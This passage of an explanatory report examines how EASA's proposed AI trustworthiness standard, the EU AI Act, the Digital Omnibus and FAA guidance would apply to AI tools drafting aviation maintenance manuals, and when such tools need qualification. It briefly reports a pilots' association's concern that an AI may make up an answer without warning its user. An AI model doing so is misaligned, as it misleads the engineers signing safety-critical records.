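A report in the May 2026 newsletter of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System describes the kind of skill that Kee wants to protect. Technicians had repeatedly replaced the same wheel on a Boeing 767, and had ordered a new antiskid module after the latest wheel arrived with a flat spot. While repeating the antiskid test, the day shift noticed that testing wheel 3 released the brake on wheel 4, and vice versa. Someone had crossed the hydraulic lines. That landing gear had had brake temperature problems for more than two years.

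An AI that had read only the maintenance records might well have recommended the new module, since the records described a faulty wheel, not crossed lines. The technicians found the cause because they knew which brake should have released and were watching the wheels. An airline that wants to keep that ability could let experienced staff use AI diagnoses freely but have trainees write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

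## What regulators require of the AI tool itself

An authorised engineer has to approve the torque edit whether a colleague or a language model drafted it, because the rules on manuals and records apply however the text was produced. Neither the FAA nor EASA has yet issued a binding rule on whether the software itself must also pass a test, and neither appears to have published anything specifically about AI-written maintenance data or records.

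### EASA's proposed standard for AI

EASA came closer to a rule on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes the draft as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Union's general law on AI. That section sets the requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight.

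These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, so an airline can't breach it.

springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A program in a publisher's office probably doesn't qualify, because it is not part of the aircraft. Someone could argue otherwise in Europe, where the manual's text belongs to the type certificate and a wrong torque value could endanger people, but that argument would make the manual the safety component rather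 than the program that helped write it.

EASA classifies AI into levels by how much it leaves to people. The levels below come from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in manual editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Counts how often each module changes |
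| 1 | Helps a person find information or decide | Drafts the torque edit for an engineer to approve |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Corrects spelling in the live manual while a writer watches |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Publishes the new torque overnight |

The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2 and divides level 1 into supplying information (1A) and supporting a decision (1B), according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots. A tool that finds the right page would be 1A, and one that proposes a torque value would probably be 1B.

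The level doesn't show how dangerous a mistake would be, because an AI that drafts a spelling correction has the same authority as one that drafts a torque value. The proposal therefore adds a risk assessment. 120magl describes five classes of hazard, from H1 for fatalities to H5 for no effect. A company combines the class of each hazard with its likelihood to determine how much assurance the system needs.

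The likelihoods are per hour of operation, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. That measure suits equipment on an aircraft better than an editing tool. If an AI takes one minute per edit and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, it makes an error about every 17 hours of operation. A wrong torque value then stays in the manual after the edit. If the manual covers 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 300,000 hours with the error in the first year. EASA would have to specify whether the likelihoods apply to the AI's operating hours or the fleet's flight hours.

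### What the proposal would ask of a company

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says companies would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. The AI would not be allowed to keep learning while in use. Its developers would have to train it separately and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

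A publisher could meet most of this with the audit trail and repeated trials described earlier, as long as its supplier does not replace the model without notice. The data requirements would be much harder to meet. EASA wants the training, validation and test data to represent the conditions in which the system will work. An airline that rents a general-purpose language model usually can't find out what text the developer trained it on, so it could show only that its own test edits were representative.

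The human factors requirements may also cause problems. 120magl explains that the AI would have to tell its user why it made a recommendation. A language model could most obviously do this by generating a paragraph of reasons, but that kind of explanation made people miss more errors in Irons and colleagues' experiment. It would be better for a publisher if EASA accepted the relevant note on the engineering drawing as an explanation.

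### Whether it covers language models and maintenance organisations

The proposal as published does not seem to have been written for language models. 120magl says it concentrates on supervised and unsupervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled or unlabelled data, and leaves generative AI for later. Language models could arguably still fall within its scope, since developers train them mostly on unlabelled text.

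However, Waller's EASA presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes several techniques. 120magl lists hybrid AI with a high safety impact among the proposal's exclusions. If so, a language model that edits torque values could fall outside the standard because its safety impact is too high. A company could then not use this standard to show that the tool is trustworthy, but the exclusion would not give it permission to use the tool without such evidence.

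The standard also excludes AI tools that verify something without an independent human check. A publisher that let a second model approve the first model's edits therefore could not rely on the standard.

In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a third version of its AI concept paper, which is technical guidance and not law. This version adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and level 3 systems. The website mefby reports that it explicitly includes generative language models. The paper is probably the best indication of what EASA would ask about such a model, but a maintenance organisation cannot get a tool approved under it.

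EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the wider project, lists maintenance organisations among the affected parties, together with design organisations and the organisations that manage airworthiness. It also lists Regulation 1321/2014, which contains the maintenance rules, among the regulations EASA intends to amend. Proposal 2025-07 sets out a general standard but doesn't make those amendments. A second proposal is supposed to connect that standard to the rules for each part of aviation.

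### What has happened since

EASA extended the public comment deadline from 10 February 2026 to 10 March. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) makes simplifying the rules a new priority, which EASA expects will reduce the number of regulatory documents. This could shorten the AI rules or delay them. EASA's list of consultations also shows a separate update of the maintenance rules, which closed for comment on 30 April. Its title does not mention AI, but anyone designing software around points 145.A.45 or 145.A.55 should check whether the update changes them.

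*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation delays the high-risk requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for the products covered by Annex I.

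Neither date is a deadline for an AI that edits manuals, because aviation gets its requirements through its own rules. The more relevant change is in Article 2 of the new regulation, which adds the instruction in Article 108 to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation and leaves aviation's existing authorities in charge (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). This matters less for maintenance than for other fields, because the original Article 108 already covered airworthiness.

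### What the FAA has published

The FAA's main publication on the subject is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which sets out principles and future work but creates no requirements. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation processes, introduce AI gradually and use industry standards. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed during use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design and use it remain responsible for what it does.

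An editing tool would count as learned AI if the publisher has fixed its model at one version. If the supplier retrains the model every month, each version is still learned AI. The roadmap doesn't specify how many trials would be enough, and the FAA does not seem to have since issued an advisory circular on AI-drafted maintenance documents.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), Notice N 1370.52, sets rules for the agency's own staff. Staff may use only approved software, and people must review all AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness. Staff may not cite AI output as direct evidence or authority for a decision, or enter non-public information into AI tools outside the government's secure systems.

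This notice applies only to FAA employees and contractors, and holding an FAA certificate doesn't make a repair station a contractor. If a manufacturer sent the FAA a draft airworthiness limitation, the notice would prohibit an inspector from pasting the unpublished draft into a public chatbot or rejecting it based only on the chatbot's output, but it wouldn't prohibit the manufacturer from using the same chatbot to write the draft. The notice had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026, so unless the FAA has renewed or replaced it, it no longer applies even to the agency's staff.

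The FAA and Boeing were both members of the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA's participation doesn't commit it to adopting the result.

### An editing tool under each system

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Required of the document now | Signed records under parts 43, 121 and 145; manual text that is acceptable or approved | Signed records under the maintenance rules; formal approval of each change to the manufacturer's instructions |
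| Required of the software now | Nothing specific to AI; AC 120-78B gives guidance on electronic records and manuals | Nothing specific to AI; the information security rules apply |
| Proposed for the software | No AI proposal for maintenance documents | Proposal 2025-07, then a second proposal covering maintenance |
| Left to the company | Choosing and testing the tool, limiting its permissions, training its users | The same, within the management system that the rules require |

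The last row contains most of the practical work, and the duty to do it varies by company. US airlines must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, and must use it when they introduce or revise a system. Adding an AI to the software that produces task cards would surely count. US repair stations generally don't need a safety management system, so one could start using an AI to draft its entries without any written analysis of what might go wrong, unless it had adopted such a system voluntarily or a customer airline insisted. European maintenance organisations must identify and manage hazards under point 145.A.200, so they would have to consider the tool before using it.

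In its conference paper, EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask about an AI system. A repair station or publisher could usefully answer them before buying a system. One question is "What should the system not be used for?" For the manufacturer's editing tool, the answer might begin with the airworthiness limitations, and the software could then be set not to open that section.

EASA also suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. One engineer may be able to check 12 technical edits on an ordinary day, but not the edits that follow an urgent design change affecting 200 modules, so the company should decide in advance whether to bring in more engineers or let the edits wait. Other questions cover how the company would detect a decline in performance, and what test evidence and audit access the authority would need. The company will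 struggle to answer these if its contract with the supplier doesn't let it keep the model's inputs and outputs.

### Whether the tool should need qualification

Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for people to use its output without checking all of it. The practice is well established in aircraft software, where developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output.

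EASA's paper applies the same approach to the AI tools that approved organisations use. If someone has "fully and independently verified" the output, the tool may not need qualification. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is not yet a requirement.

The US repair industry would probably want fewer requirements for the tool. ARSA and AEA have argued that the regulations treat paper and computer records alike. They were not discussing AI, but by the same reasoning a repair station could use any drafting tool as long as the signed entries complied. This reasoning has considerable merit. A wrong torque value is equally wrong whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, and a named person is already responsible for it. Publishers also write manuals with word processors and spelling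 checkers that no regulator has certified.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants much stricter requirements. It told Halldale that AI systems in several areas, including maintenance, "must be regulated and certified to the same standards as any other system". It considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, unsuitable for such uses, and points out that an AI may make up an answer without warning its user. A language model would have great difficulty meeting these requirements.

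The association's standard is less clear than it sounds, because other software for writing manuals is not certified either. Unlike a word processor, though, a generative AI tool can supply the torque value itself. Relying on the signature also assumes that the signer will notice an error, and the doctors checking AI-drafted replies often didn't. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

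EASA's test is therefore the most sensible of the three, if companies take the word "fully" seriously. If an engineer finds the torque values and serial numbers on the drawing before seeing the AI's, and checks every difference from the previous issue, the AI's edit has probably been fully checked. An engineer who samples one edit in ten leaves the other nine unchecked.

Some outputs are almost impossible to verify this way. Suppose the AI also lists every other document that contains the old torque value. The engineer can confirm that each listed document belongs there, but someone would have to repeat the search to find out whether any are missing. If the company treats the list as complete, it is relying on unverified output, even though an engineer has read and signed it. By EASA's reasoning, that use would need qualification, even though the drafting might not.

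Qualifying a language model would be slow, and the publisher would have to repeat the full set of trials for each new version. The ordinary software that compares the draft with the previous issue is a better candidate to qualify. It is small and does the same thing every time, so a test result stays valid until someone changes the program. The engineer also depends on it more than on the AI. Nobody rereads 3,000 tokens to check that only the tightening step has changed, so if the comparison misses a deleted warning, the engineer will approve the edit without knowing the warning is gone.
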